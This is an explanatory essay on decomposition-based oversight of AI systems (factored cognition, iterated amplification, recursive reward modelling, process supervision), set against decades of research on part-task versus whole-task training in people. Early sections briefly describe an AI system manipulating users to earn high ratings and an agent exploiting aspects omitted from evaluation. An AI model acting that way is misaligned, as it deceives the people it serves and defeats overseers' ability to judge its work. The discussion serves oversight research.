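# When supervising the parts of a task fails to produce skill at the whole

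## What does oversight by decomposition assume about skill?

Decomposition-based oversight is a family of methods for supervising an artificial intelligence (AI) system on work that nobody can judge as a whole. The overseer splits the task into parts small enough to judge, judges them, and relies on the results for the whole. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Ought, a research non-profit, set out the best-known versions between 2018 and 2023. Every version depends on an assumption about how skill at the parts relates to skill at the whole. Psychologists had been testing an assumption of this kind on people since about 1960, mostly with steering and manual control tasks.

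Oversight by decomposition is meant to supply a training signal for work that people cannot evaluate directly. An AI system learns from such a signal, which may be a set of good answers to imitate or a score to maximise. A program can compute the score in a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes harder work, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, as "beyond human scale". One person cannot do such work, or take in enough of it to judge somebody else's attempt. Developers could in principle wait for results, such as a few years of growth figures, but a system learns very slowly from that kind of feedback. Instead, they usually reward something measurable that tends to accompany the result they want. But if they train a system hard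 on user satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society, it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Size is only one obstacle to oversight. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists others. The material can be very technical, like machine code, or tangled, like a corporate network, and its effects can appear late, like those of a new gene in an ecosystem. Splitting the work helps with some of these obstacles more than others. A long document is easy to divide into passages, but dividing a task doesn't make its delayed effects appear any sooner.

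### Four schemes

Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines factored cognition as breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Andreas Stuhlmüller explained the set-up in a 2018 talk for Ought. Each question gets a workspace, where one person works on it for a short time, perhaps fifteen minutes. That person can answer, make notes, or pose sub-questions, which go to other people in their own workspaces. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces, so nobody builds up a private understanding that the record misses. A book or other large object is passed as a pointer, a reference that a worker can open when needed. The human judges one small question at a time, and Ought (2018) expected the pieces to suit supervisors "who don't know the big picture". A machine-learning system then learns to imitate the recorded actions. Stuhlmüller left open how much thinking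 can be decomposed in this way. He gave the hard case of a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook, which a reader solves with concepts built up over many easier problems.

Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed iterated amplification, which involves a human expert H and a learner X. Given a question Q, H thinks of a useful sub-question, a copy of X answers it, and after several rounds of this H composes an answer A. Amplifyᴴ(X) denotes the whole team of H and the copies of X. X then trains on the pairs (Q, A) until it can give such answers alone, and the improved X becomes the assistant for the next round. To choose between two designs for a city's transit system, H might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each, and then weigh the replies. H judges which sub-questions matter and how to combine the answers, including any value judgements.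 Nobody scores the final answer against an outside standard. The scheme therefore depends on H and several copies of X doing better together than one copy alone, even if only slightly.

Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling, which splits up the evaluation of a task but not the task itself. In ordinary reward modelling, a person gives feedback on what an agent has done, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent is trained to score well on the predictions. In the recursive version, an agent A₁ that has already learned an easier task helps the person evaluate a more capable agent A₂. For example, if A₂ is learning to write fantasy novels, reading each one would take days, so assistants summarise the plot, check the spelling and report on how the characters develop, and the person uses those reports to judge the novel. Leike and colleagues say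 the list of aspects evaluated must be exhaustive, because A₂ may push any omitted aspect in any direction.

In process supervision, a human marks the steps of a solution that a model has written. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes it as rewarding each correct step of reasoning, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the correct final answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind gave annotators a school mathematics problem, a reference solution and the model's attempt, and asked them to find the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if its content was wrong or if it had to be undone to reach the right solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people label steps positive, negative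 or neutral; a valid but unhelpful step, for example, was neutral. They trained a reward model to predict whether each step was correct, and multiplied its probabilities to score the complete solution. The labels in that study trained only the reward model, which then picked the best of many solutions, so "supervising the process" can mean improving the model that judges solutions without changing the model that writes them.

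### What the learner practises

For skill, what the learner does during training matters more than the size of the pieces. Three arrangements are possible. In isolated-part training, the learner practises the parts separately and never the whole. In part-by-part grading, the learner attempts the whole task and the supervisor grades each part. With assembled targets, the supervisor builds a complete answer from parts and the learner trains to give that answer directly.

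The four schemes do not match these arrangements one to one. Iterated amplification uses assembled targets. Process supervision is part-by-part grading if the grades train the solver. Factored cognition begins as isolated-part training, because a system that imitates single moves in single workspaces never works through a whole problem. Stuhlmüller hoped to later train systems that stand in for whole trees of workspaces. Recursive reward modelling uses two of the arrangements. The agent that writes the novel attempts the whole task and receives a judgement that combines assessments of separate aspects, while the agent that checks the spelling trains on that narrow task.

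An invented example shows how much the arrangements differ. An online shop's order page crashes whenever a customer has left the postcode blank. The repair has three parts: locating the fault, changing the code, and writing tests for the change. The fault is in a shared function that looks up addresses. When the function finds no postcode, it returns a special "missing" value that the order page cannot display. The repair makes it return blank text instead. The new tests load the order page with and without a postcode, and both pass. But the shipping module, in another part of the program, had used the "missing" value to hold back parcels with incomplete addresses. It now receives blank text, treats the address as complete, and prints labels with no postcode.

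A reviewer who saw only one part would find little to object to. The location is right, the change is short and fixes the crash, and the tests cover the fault that the customer reported. Better tests would have caught the problem, but writing them required knowing what the shipping module does with addresses, and none of the briefs for the three parts called for that knowledge. CeSIA's *Task Decomposition*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, lists independence among the properties of a good split, meaning that workers should be able to complete each sub-task without relying on the others or on the overall task. Repairing the address function looks independent in this sense, but doing it correctly requires knowledge of the shipping module.

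A model trained on isolated parts would do thousands of exercises in locating faults, thousands in editing code at a given location, and thousands in writing tests for finished changes. It might become excellent at each without ever having to choose an edit based on what else uses the function, or to reconsider the location after a test gave an odd result. It would first have to do these things when given a complete repair job.

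Under part-by-part grading, the same model carries out the complete repair and can look at the shipping module along the way. But the grader gives good marks to the location, the edit and the tests, and training strengthens whatever produced them. Searching for other code that uses the function would have earned the model nothing extra. By the rule that Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators, the edit deserves a bad mark, because no correct repair can follow without undoing it. To apply that rule, the grader must be able to recognize that the edit rules out a correct repair.

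To assemble a training target for a bug report, a supervisor asks where the fault is, what change would fix it and what tests would confirm the fix, then combines the answers into one repair. The learner trains to go straight from the report to that repair, so it also learns to reproduce any error the repair contains. If the supervisor also asks which other modules call the function, the target improves, and the learner benefits without having to ask that question itself. Christiano and colleagues stressed that the learner need not copy the decomposition, which training discards, and may find ways to solve the problem as a whole. They considered this an advantage because solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient.

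Experiments on part practice in people, in which one group practises components separately and then everyone performs the complete task, bear most directly on isolated-part training. Even there the match is loose, because human trainees normally go on to put the parts together under instruction, and a model in pure isolated-part training does not. *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance* (Plott, McDermott and colleagues, 2014), a research report for the US Army, defines part-task training as practising the parts separately *before* practising the whole. The human results are only an analogy for part-by-part grading and assembled targets, in which the learner does produce whole answers.

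### Skill, output and verdict

When the parcels go out without postcodes, three different things may have failed, and the remedies differ.

A single model that has mastered locating bugs, editing code and testing fixes may still lack the skill to complete a repair. Evaluators can test for that skill by giving the model whole repair jobs without help.

The assembled output can also fail when every part was done well. Suppose three specialists, people or models, each complete their part of a repair competently, and a fourth person merges their work. The merged repair breaks shipping, although everyone had the skill their part required. More training for the specialists would not help, because the problem is how the system divides the work and passes information along. Running the merged repair in the complete program tests for this.

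The overseer's verdict can also fail, independently of the work. An overseer who approves this repair because all three parts passed inspection is wrong, though the same method would give the right verdict on a repair to a function that nothing else uses. An overseer can also reject a sound repair because one step looks odd. Measuring the verdict's accuracy requires knowing whether the whole is sound, which takes either an outside check or a judge who knows more than the overseer.

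Work on process supervision shows how easily measures of skill at a whole task and at its parts can be confused. Uesato and colleagues reported two error rates for the same models. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose written reasoning contains a wrong step. A model can do well on final answers and badly on traces, so neither success at the whole nor success at the parts guarantees the other.

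### The component fluency hypothesis

Isolated-part training depends on the claim that drilling the individual components of a complex skill improves performance of the whole skill. *Analysis of Part-Task Training Using the Backward-Transfer Technique* (Goettl and Shute, 1996), a study of training on a desktop flight simulator for the US Air Force, calls this the "component fluency hypothesis", a name taken from a 1990 paper by Carlson, Khoo and Elliot.

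Goettl and Shute report three assumptions beneath it, which they credit to Carlson, Sullivan and Schneider (1989):

- Complex skills consist of a hierarchy of basic component skills together with strategies for organising them.
- People have a limited capacity for mental processing.
- Fluency in the components is critical to skilled performance of the complex task.

The case for part practice is reasonable. A beginner who attempts the whole task runs out of attention, so it makes sense to practise the components until they take little effort and attempt the whole task later. But Goettl and Shute add that experimental support has been modest at best.

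The hierarchy in the first assumption contains organising strategies as well as components, but drilling the components doesn't exercise those strategies. In the shop's case, checking who else depends on a function before changing it is an organising strategy, and it belongs to none of the three parts. Someone who accepts all three assumptions can also still doubt the hypothesis, because fluency may be necessary for the whole skill but not sufficient.

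The other feature is whose limited capacity the division accommodates. In human training, the instructor divides the task to help the learner, whereas decomposition-based oversight divides it to help the judge. Stuhlmüller's fifteen-minute workspaces suit what a person can take in during a short sitting, and there is no particular reason why dividing a task this way should suit the system that has to learn from it. The capacity argument gives a reason to expect part practice to help a beginner who struggles with the whole task, but not a learner who could have managed it even though the supervisor could not.

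The other arrangements make different assumptions. Part-by-part grading assumes that the grades reflect how well the learner joins the parts. It does not assume that the component skills add up to the whole skill by themselves, because the learner practises joining them. With assembled targets, only the supervisor has the organising skill at first, and the learner has to learn it from finished answers. Christiano and colleagues warned that the training questions must be broad enough to cover every sub-question the method will pose as well as the questions people care about.

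### Ways of dividing a task

Research on human training distinguishes several ways to divide a task, and most later work follows a 1985 review by Wightman and Lintern. Segmentation separates parts that a person performs one after another. McDermott, Carolan and colleagues (2013), in *Transferring from the Simulator to a Live Robotic Environment*, give the steps of a surgical procedure as an example. Goettl and Shute cite an air-to-ground attack, which instructors divide into the downwind leg, the base leg, the roll-in and the final approach. Fractionation separates parts that a person performs at the same time, such as holding a heading while holding an altitude, or working the clutch while moving the gear lever. Simplification keeps all the parts but makes the task easier, for instance by relaxing time pressure or reducing the number of targets.

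Fractionation removes practice in time-sharing, the skill of dividing attention and action between things that happen together, while segmentation leaves that practice largely intact. A driver who practises the clutch on Monday and the gear lever on Tuesday has not practised time-sharing. McDermott and colleagues explain that a learner can practise it only in the whole task.

Software repair can be segmented into locating the fault, changing the code and testing the change, but these steps depend on one another. The right change depends on facts about the rest of the program, which the programmer has to keep in mind throughout, and a failed test may mean starting again. Psychologists call the degree to which a task's parts depend on one another its organisation, and the order of the steps does not determine it. A complete repair in a tiny program with two modules would simplify the job while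 keeping this dependence, and an overseer could still judge the result as a whole.

### Measuring transfer

Transfer is the effect of practising one task on performance of another. Plott and colleagues distinguish near transfer, to tasks that resemble the practised one, from far transfer, to tasks that differ so much in structure or difficulty that learners must adapt what they know. When learners practise part of a task, the other task is usually the whole task.

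A typical experiment gives one group practice on the parts and another group an equal amount of practice on the whole, then tests both on the whole. Suppose that the part-trained group averages 80 points and the whole-trained group 100. The transfer ratio divides the part-trained group's score by the whole-trained group's:

80 ÷ 100 = 0.8

A ratio of 1 means that the two kinds of practice did equally well. A ratio above 1 means that part training was the better use of the time, and a ratio below 1 means that it was the worse. When a low score is good, as with collisions or seconds taken, one has to invert the fraction, or the worse group will appear to have done better.

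A part-trained group can improve and still end with a ratio of 0.8. Suppose that beginners score 50, and that part practice raises their score to 80 while whole practice raises it to 100. Part practice then produces 60 per cent of the gain from whole practice. Goettl and Shute separate two comparisons for this reason. Transfer compares the part-trained group with the whole-trained group's performance as beginners, while differential transfer compares the two groups after equal practice. In their usage, negative differential transfer means that the training interfered with the skill, and a positive figure below 100 per cent means that it helped, but less efficiently than practising the whole. Some writers on training call any ratio below 1 negative transfer, which makes the same result sound much worse.

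The ratio takes no account of how much individuals vary. Hedges' g does. It divides the difference between the two group averages by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread within the groups, and then applies a small correction for small samples. If the standard deviation in the example is 20 points, g before correction is:

(80 − 100) ÷ 20 = −1.0

With twenty people in each group, the correction brings this to about −0.98. If scores spread twice as widely, with a standard deviation of 40, the uncorrected figure shrinks to −0.5, but the ratio is still 0.8. The ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on where the scale starts. Adding 100 points to every score raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 but leaves g unchanged. Reviewers who combine many experiments therefore have good reason to report both.

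Goettl and Shute point out that part training with a transfer ratio below 1 can still be worthwhile if it is sufficiently safer or cheaper than practising the whole task, as with aircraft simulators. Overseers who split tasks could make a similar argument, but measuring transfer in either case requires a score for the whole task. A flight instructor can get that score by watching the trainee fly, but nobody has one for work beyond human scale, which is why the overseer split the task. Researchers therefore have to test decomposition on tasks whose answers they can check by other means. Christiano and colleagues used five algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the human who splits the questions. They acknowledged that such experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting tasks in the real world.

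## When is it better to practise the parts than the whole?

Psychologists compared part and whole practice on memorised verse before they turned to steering and manual control. In 1900 Steffens had some learners study a whole stanza and others study a text in segments, and those who studied the whole stanza did better. *A Review of the Literature on Part-Task and Whole-Task Training* (Teague, Gittelman and Park, 1994) reports that many later experiments had serious flaws, such as a single subject who was also the experimenter, and that whole practice had only a small advantage. In the 1930s researchers began to ask which features of a task make one kind of practice better than the other. George Briggs and James Naylor studied that question in two experiments in the early 1960s.

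A 1962 study compared four ways of training people on a three-dimensional tracking task. In tracking, a person uses a control to keep a marker on target, and in three dimensions they must correct three errors at once. A trainer can make this easier by changing how the marker responds. A marker that moves exactly as far as the control is easy to manage, while one that keeps speeding up as long as the control is held to one side is hard. According to Goettl and Shute, the male undergraduates who trained on simple responses carried some skill over to the complex ones, but gained less than they would have from practising the full task.

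### A rule about interdependence

A year later, Naylor and Briggs (1963), in *Effects of task complexity and task organization on the relative efficiency*, varied how far the parts of the task depended on one another. They used a Markov prediction task, in which a person watches a sequence of events and predicts the next one. The chances of each possible next event depend on the present event. Perfect prediction is impossible, but people improve as they learn which events tend to follow which. The events vary along several dimensions, which can be independent or linked.

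An invented example shows why the link matters. A lamp lights up red or green, on the left or on the right, and the learner has to predict the next colour. If the next colour depends only on the present colour, somebody who practises with the positions hidden loses nothing. Now suppose that green follows a red lamp on the left nine times in ten, but follows a red lamp on the right only once in ten. A learner who knows both facts can be right 90 per cent of the time after a red lamp. If red appears equally often on each side, a learner who practises on colours alone sees green follow red in this share of cases:

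(0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.5

That learner will conclude that red doesn't help predict the next colour, and more practice on colours will strengthen that conclusion. The learner needs to know how colour and position combine, which nobody can learn by studying colour alone.

Naylor and Briggs crossed two levels of complexity with two levels of organisation and two training methods, which made eight groups. Half the groups practised the whole task. The other half used progressive-part practice, in which a learner practises one part, then practises it together with the next, and keeps adding parts until the task is complete. They had predicted that the three factors would interact, and the data supported this. They concluded that whole practice should be better for highly organised tasks at every level of complexity, while part practice becomes the better method as complexity rises if a task's dimensions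 are independent.

The rule makes sense because learners gain nothing from seeing independent dimensions together, and each additional dimension is one more thing to attend to, so at some point it is better to practise them one at a time. When the dimensions are linked, the links are part of what the learner has to learn. The experiment used only two levels of complexity, so it can't show how complex a task must be before practising the parts works better, and predicting sequences is a narrow skill. But it tested a prediction made beforehand, since Naylor had reached the same rule in 1962 from a review of thirty years of experiments.

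The part-trained groups used progressive-part practice, which includes a good deal of joining the parts. Even so, the rule favours practising the whole for organised tasks. Learners who practised the parts only separately would start the complete task with even less of the skill it requires.

### Exceptions and a contrary rule

Later experiments gave the rule mixed support. Teague and colleagues cite Stammers's 1980 complaint that few people had tested the rule directly and that some of those who did got contrary results. In 1968, for example, Anderson gave first-grade children concept-learning problems and found better retention after part practice on a difficult, highly organised task, although under the rule whole practice should have worked better. Stammers had 72 students track dots on a screen. As complexity rose, whole practice gave an advantage early in learning but not later.

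Stammers blamed the inconsistency partly on definitions, because researchers had not agreed on how to measure complexity or organisation, or even quite what the words meant. In a Markov task, the experimenter sets the organisation with a table of probabilities. There is no such table for playing a keyboard or landing an aircraft, so a researcher whose result doesn't match the prediction can always decide afterwards that the task was less organised than it looked.

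In *Instructional Control and Part/Whole-Task Training*, a report for the US Air Force, Mattoon (1994) gives nearly the opposite advice, recommending part practice when the subtasks are highly integrated, so that performance on one affects performance on another. Mattoon also reports that most studies from 1900 to the early 1960s favoured whole practice, while later work with simulations leaned towards parts.

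Mattoon's own experiment suggests how evidence could support both pieces of advice. Forty-eight male students in an officer-training programme learned to read a simulated cockpit display and mark where another aircraft was and which way it pointed. The display gave one angle for the aircraft's position and another for its heading relative to the pilot. To mark the heading correctly, a student usually had to add the two angles, so the second part of the task depended on the first. When the computer decided who needed extra instruction, students who practised the parts marked targets faster and spent less time on instruction than those who practised the whole task.

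The "parts" in that experiment were unusual, though. The first lesson covered position alone. The second covered heading alone, using aircraft straight ahead, where the position angle is zero and there is nothing to add. The third covered position and heading together for aircraft on the left, and the fourth did the same for aircraft on the right. So from the third lesson onwards, students were practising the addition that makes the task integrated. The result is good evidence for introducing a task with dependent parts gently, but it has little bearing on learners who never encounter the dependence.

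Teague and colleagues give simpler advice that hardly mentions organisation. They recommend whole practice if the trainee can make a reasonable attempt at the whole task, because dividing a task and putting it back together takes effort. They recommend part practice if the task is highly complex or dangerous. This advice bases the choice on what the learner can manage rather than on what an instructor can judge.

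### Parts in sequence and parts at the same time

It is much easier to observe whether parts happen one after another or at the same time than how far they depend on one another. Wightman and Lintern sorted experiments on manual skills by this difference in timing in their 1985 review. As McDermott and colleagues summarise it, the review found limited support for part practice overall, with an advantage when the parts were segments of a sequence but not when people had to perform them together.

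Goettl and Shute read the same review a little differently. They say Wightman and Lintern concluded that fractionation, which separates simultaneous parts, does beat whole practice if the trainer chooses the parts by a systematic procedure. They point to successes with Space Fortress, a computer game built by psychologists to study complex skills, and to failures in studies by Adams in 1960 and Stammers in 1980. On both readings, splitting simultaneous parts is the riskier choice, but they differ on whether careful analysis of the task can make it work.

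Wightman (1983), in *Part-Task Training Strategies in Simulated Carrier Landing Final Approach Training*, connected this question to the work of Naylor and Briggs. Wightman argued that fractionation had done worse than whole practice on continuous tasks that were highly complex and had highly interdependent components. Many flying tasks are like this, so Wightman thought fractionation was unlikely to work for them and tested segmentation instead.

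Wightman studied people learning to land a simulated aircraft on a carrier. Goettl and Shute report that in the version Wightman published with Sistrunk in 1987, trainees began 2,000 feet from touchdown, later started from 4,000 feet, and finally flew the full approach from 6,000 feet. They did better on the full approach than trainees who had practised only that for an equivalent amount. Wightman found that people with poor motor skills suffered most from whole practice. People with good motor skills also started the test behind after whole practice, but quickly caught up.

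This way of splitting a landing preserves much of the whole task. The trainee still has to manage the glide path, the line-up with the deck and the angle of the aircraft at the same time. Every approach ends in a landing, so each new segment leads straight into the ones the trainee already knows. Short approaches also concentrate practice where mistakes matter most, because tolerances narrow as the aircraft nears the deck. The experiment shows that dividing a task into consecutive segments can work well, but in this case the trainer rejoined the segments during training.

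### Combining the experiments

In 2013 Christopher Wickens and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many experiments, on part-task training. Plott and colleagues set out its results for the US Army. Twenty-two studies met the criteria and yielded 65 comparisons of a group trained on the parts with a group trained on the whole task. The reviewers required a control group and excluded studies of school-aged children and the elderly, so Anderson's first-graders would not have qualified. They separately analysed training that starts easy and becomes harder. All the figures describe performance on the whole task after training and leave out the resources used in training.

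| Comparison | Transfer ratio | Hedges' g |
|---|---:|---:|
| Part practice overall | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Parts concurrent in the whole task | 0.71 | −0.35 |
| More difficult tasks | 0.83 | −0.10 |
| Less difficult tasks | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| Experienced trainees | 0.84 | −0.93 |
| Novices | 0.84 | −0.25 |
| Instructor present | 0.85 | −0.43 |
| Instructor absent | 1.11 | +0.40 |
| Variable-priority training | 1.27 | +0.74 |

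Overall, the part-trained groups did 13 per cent worse. Plott and colleagues report that part training neither helped nor hurt when people performed the parts in sequence, but that it led to 29 per cent worse performance when they performed the parts at the same time. Variable-priority training, in which learners always do the whole task but shift their emphasis from one part to another, produced much better results than its comparison conditions. Plott and colleagues take this as indirect support for the view that people need to practise simultaneous parts together.

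The overall figure depends on which tasks experimenters happened to choose. Suppose that every comparison involved either sequential parts with a ratio of exactly 1 or concurrent parts with a ratio of 0.71. An average of 0.87 would then mean that about 45 per cent of the comparisons were concurrent:

0.45 × 0.71 + 0.55 × 1 ≈ 0.87

If experimenters had used concurrent parts 80 per cent of the time, the same two effects would have averaged 0.77. A trainer with a particular task in mind should therefore pay more attention to the kind of task than to the 13 per cent.

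The results on difficulty and experience broadly fit cognitive load theory, which guided the analysis. Like the component fluency hypothesis, the theory starts from learners' limited mental capacity, so splitting the task should help most when it is hard or the learner is new to it. Part practice was at less of a disadvantage on harder tasks, much as Naylor and Briggs would expect for tasks with independent parts, but it was still worse than whole practice there, with a ratio of 0.83.

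The reviewers were surprised that part practice did worse than whole practice when an instructor was present and better when there was none. If instructors added to the learner's load, they should have done more harm in whole practice, where the load is already higher, which would produce the opposite result. Plott and colleagues speculate that instructors sometimes gave feedback that conflicted with the feedback from computer-based training. The experiments with instructors may also have used different tasks, since instructors were not assigned to experiments at random.

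### How much weight the averages can bear

The ratio and Hedges' g point the same way throughout the analysis, apart from the comparison by experience, where the ratio shows no difference at all. Plott and colleagues treat this agreement in sign as a reason to trust the simpler ratio. The sizes are harder to reconcile. The overall ratio of 0.87 is statistically significant, and the overall g of −0.06 is not, and is close to nothing. If whole-trained people averaged 100 points and part-trained people 87, a g of −0.06 would require a standard deviation of about 217 points:

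13 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 217

Scores hardly ever spread that widely around an average of 100. More likely, the two figures summarise different sets of experiments. Calculating g requires data on how much individuals varied, which the reviewers could obtain for only 35 of the 65 comparisons, so the other 30 count only towards the ratio. For concurrent parts, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 83 points, which is wide but believable, and both measures show a real disadvantage to practising the parts. The finding on concurrent parts is therefore more reliable.

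The comparison by experience has a similar problem. Experienced trainees and novices have the same ratio, 0.84, so only g supports the claim that experience makes part practice more harmful. A 16-point loss from 100 gives a g of −0.93 if the standard deviation is 17, but −0.25 if it is 64. Experienced people probably perform more alike than beginners, which may explain part of the gap in g. Plott and colleagues call the evidence modest.

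The difficulty figures don't cover all the experiments either. Harder tasks have a ratio of 0.83 and easier ones 0.60, yet the overall ratio is 0.87. An average lies between the averages of the groups it combines, so some comparisons with better results for part practice must belong to neither group.

There is also the matter of counting. The reviewers treated every comparison as independent evidence, including several from the same study. Comparisons within a study share a task, a laboratory and often a control group, so an oddity in one tends to turn up in the others. With 65 comparisons from 22 studies, the average is about three per study. If results from the same study have a correlation of 0.5, which is a guess for the sake of illustration, the usual formula for clustered data gives:

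1 + (2.95 − 1) × 0.5 ≈ 1.98

65 ÷ 1.98 ≈ 33

The 65 comparisons would then carry about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the margin of error would be about 1.4 times as wide as it appears. A result that was only just significant might no longer be significant, though the average would not be biased in either direction. A study with many comparisons also counts for more than a study with one, regardless of quality.

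### Interdependence is not the same as concurrency

The meta-analysis sorts tasks by when their parts happen, and the 1963 rule sorts them by whether the parts depend on one another. The two are easy to confuse because the standard examples of concurrent parts are also interdependent. For example, a pilot who banks to change heading loses some lift and has to correct the altitude. Other tasks have only one of these properties. Driving a vehicle while looking out for threats combines two concurrent parts that interact mostly by competing for attention. The repair to the online shop's order page has interdependent steps that follow one another.

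Some tasks have neither property. Teague and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment in which Nettlebeck and Kirby taught 30 women with mild intellectual disabilities to thread an industrial sewing machine. The steps follow one another and separate easily into independent subtasks. Part practice shortened the learning and improved performance, as expected under both ways of sorting tasks.

Splitting up concurrent parts removes practice in time-sharing, which a learner might make up fairly quickly once the parts come together, especially if each part already takes little effort. Splitting up interdependent parts can remove information, as it did for the learner who saw the colours of the lamps without their positions, and getting faster at the parts can't replace that information. So although practising sequential parts separately does no harm on average, it could still do harm in an interdependent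 sequence like the software repair.

Practising the whole task can work better even when its steps come one after another. In one study, 51 trainee teachers learned to prepare a grade book in Excel. One group saw and practised a series of smaller tasks separately, while the other was introduced to the entire skill at the start and practised complete grade books throughout. The whole-task group did significantly better on both a test of the skill itself and a transfer test.

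Interdependence is a plausible explanation. For instance, a formula for a final grade has to match the layout of the marks, and someone who practises formulas on a ready-made sheet never has to choose that layout. But the whole-task lessons followed a detailed model of instruction built around complete tasks, so the two groups may have differed in more than the size of what they practised. The experiment compared two ways of teaching and did not vary the interdependence of the steps, whereas Naylor and Briggs did.

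McDermott and colleagues tested the opposite combination, in which parts are concurrent but largely separate. Thirty-nine people learned to drive a small ground robot by remote control along a set route, spot vehicles, and identify each as friendly, enemy or neutral. They drove and spotted vehicles at the same time, and identified each vehicle after spotting it. The parts were not completely separate, because drivers often had to bring the robot closer to identify a vehicle.

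All the trainees practised in a simulator and moved to a real robot a week later. In the simulator, one group practised the parts, a second practised the whole task, and a third practised the parts and then the whole. A fourth group practised the parts in the simulator and again on the real robot before attempting the whole task there. To succeed, trainees had to find and identify every vehicle within a time limit, with no collisions or wrong turns. They repeated the whole task on the real robot until they succeeded or ran out of time for further attempts. Twenty-nine of the 39 trainees succeeded, and the four groups had similar success rates.

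The group with part practice on the real robot had fewer collisions and needed fewer attempts to reach the standard. It also spent 46 per cent less time on the live robot than the other groups did on average. The extra driving practice consisted of three runs that took an average of 97 seconds. This group still had fewer collisions in a later test without a set route. Plott and colleagues suggest that these trainees could concentrate on combining driving with spotting, while the others also had to get used to the real robot.

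This is a useful but narrow exception to the rule that parts performed at the same time should be practised together. The successful group had extra practice on the real robot before its first test, and no group had the same amount of extra whole-task practice by then. McDermott and colleagues argue from the learning curves that the additional time does not explain all of the benefit, but a group with extra whole-task practice would have tested this more directly. The trainees also went on to practise the complete task many times, so the experiment supports short part practice as preparation for whole practice, not as a replacement for it.

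McDermott and colleagues found no difference in later performance between trainees who practised the parts in the simulator and those who practised the whole. With about ten people in each group, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. The average disadvantage of part practice for concurrent parts in the meta-analysis was 0.35, which an experiment of this size would usually miss. In one comparison that came close to significance (p = 0.065), trainees who had only whole practice in the simulator needed fewer attempts than those who practised the parts and then the whole. The meta-analysis includes the robot experiment, so the experiment does not independently confirm the averages.

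The timing of the test could also change whether part or whole practice looks better. Hillman (2020), in *Part-Task Training versus Whole-Task Training for Simple versus Complex Tasks*, points out that most researchers had tested people immediately after training or within about a week, and set out to measure immediate performance and retention separately. For Stammers's students and Wightman's more skilful trainees, a difference between training methods faded with further practice. An early test can therefore measure how quickly people adjust to the complete task rather than how well they will eventually perform it, which is what the trainer wants to know. The robot drivers were tested a week after training, which is a long gap by the standards of this research but is still short for a skill people are supposed to keep.

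## Why do well-practised parts break down when performed together?

The 29 per cent loss for parts that people perform at the same time is a pooled average, and it does not show why the loss occurs. Two tasks together might demand more attention than a person has. Dividing time between them, or combining their results into one response, might be a skill that nobody can practise on one task alone. Practising each part separately might also create habits that interfere when people perform the parts together.

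### Competition for attention

If attention is the problem, the remedy is to practise each task until it needs hardly any. Psychologists call such a skill automatic, meaning it is fast, takes little effort and runs largely without deliberate control. Two automatic tasks should then combine easily.

*The Role of Practice in Dual-Task Performance* (Schneider and Detweiler, 1987) reviews a 1984 experiment by Schneider and Fisk in which people searched displays for words belonging to a category. In the consistent version, people always had to respond to the same words, the condition under which search becomes automatic. In the inconsistent version, a target on one trial could be something to ignore on the next. After 1,755 trials of each version alone, people had to search for words and digits at the same time. Word detection fell by 45 per cent in the consistent version and 49 per cent in the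 inconsistent one, and digit detection fell by more than a quarter in both.

After four more sessions of searching for words and digits together, people returned to their single-task level on the consistent version but never improved on the inconsistent one. Consistency therefore helped, but only once people practised the two searches together.

More practice on one task alone also brings diminishing returns. In 1958 Bahrick and Shelly had people practise a visual reaction task over 25 sessions, and added a listening task in sessions 3, 14 and 25. For the group with the most consistent signals, the listening task lowered visual performance by 15 per cent in session 3 and about 8 per cent in session 14. In session 25, after ten more sessions of visual practice alone, the drop was no smaller.

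Practising two tasks together can remove the slowdown from combining them, at least for some tasks. *Simultaneous cognitive operations in working memory after dual-task practice* describes six students who learned to update two items in memory, one by numerical steps and the other by spatial steps. At first, most of them were much slower when they had to do both steps at once. After 24 sessions, doing both took no longer than the slower of the two did separately, so the initial limit was not fixed.

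### Time-sharing as a separate skill

An experienced pilot can hold a conversation while flying and a novice can't. This doesn't prove the experienced pilot is better at time-sharing, because flying may just take less of that pilot's attention. To establish that time-sharing is a separate skill, researchers have to show that practising two tasks together brings a benefit that practising each one alone does not.

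Rieck, Ogden and Anderson (1980), in *An Investigation of Varying Amounts of Component-Task Practice on Dual-Task Performance*, tried this with very short training. One group had four three-minute trials of a tracking task alone. Another had four trials of tracking while crossing out digits, and three more groups had mixtures of the two. Everyone then performed two new pairs of tasks. One pair combined the familiar tracking task with a reaction task, and the other combined two new tasks.

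Schneider and Detweiler report that the amount of single-task practice explained only 2 per cent of the variation in dual-task scores, while the amount of dual-task practice explained 28 to 35 per cent. On the pair with the familiar tracking task, the benefit rose linearly with dual-task practice. The people who only tracked and those who always tracked while crossing out digits each spent twelve minutes tracking, so extra tracking practice can't explain the difference between them. But twelve minutes is far too short to make a skill automatic, and Schneider and Detweiler caution against reading too much into the result.

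In *A quasi-linear control theory analysis of timesharing skills*, Damos and Wickens (1977) looked for the skills people use to do two tasks at once, such as processing two streams of information in parallel or switching rapidly between tasks. They studied practice on two very different pairs of tasks, one with two tracking tasks and the other with two tasks that involved processing discrete items, and examined whether skill transferred from one pair to the other. They returned to the question in *The identification and transfer of time-sharing skills* (1980). They treat time-sharing as a matter of how people interleave two tasks, including when they sample information from each and when they respond, rather than how little attention either task needs.

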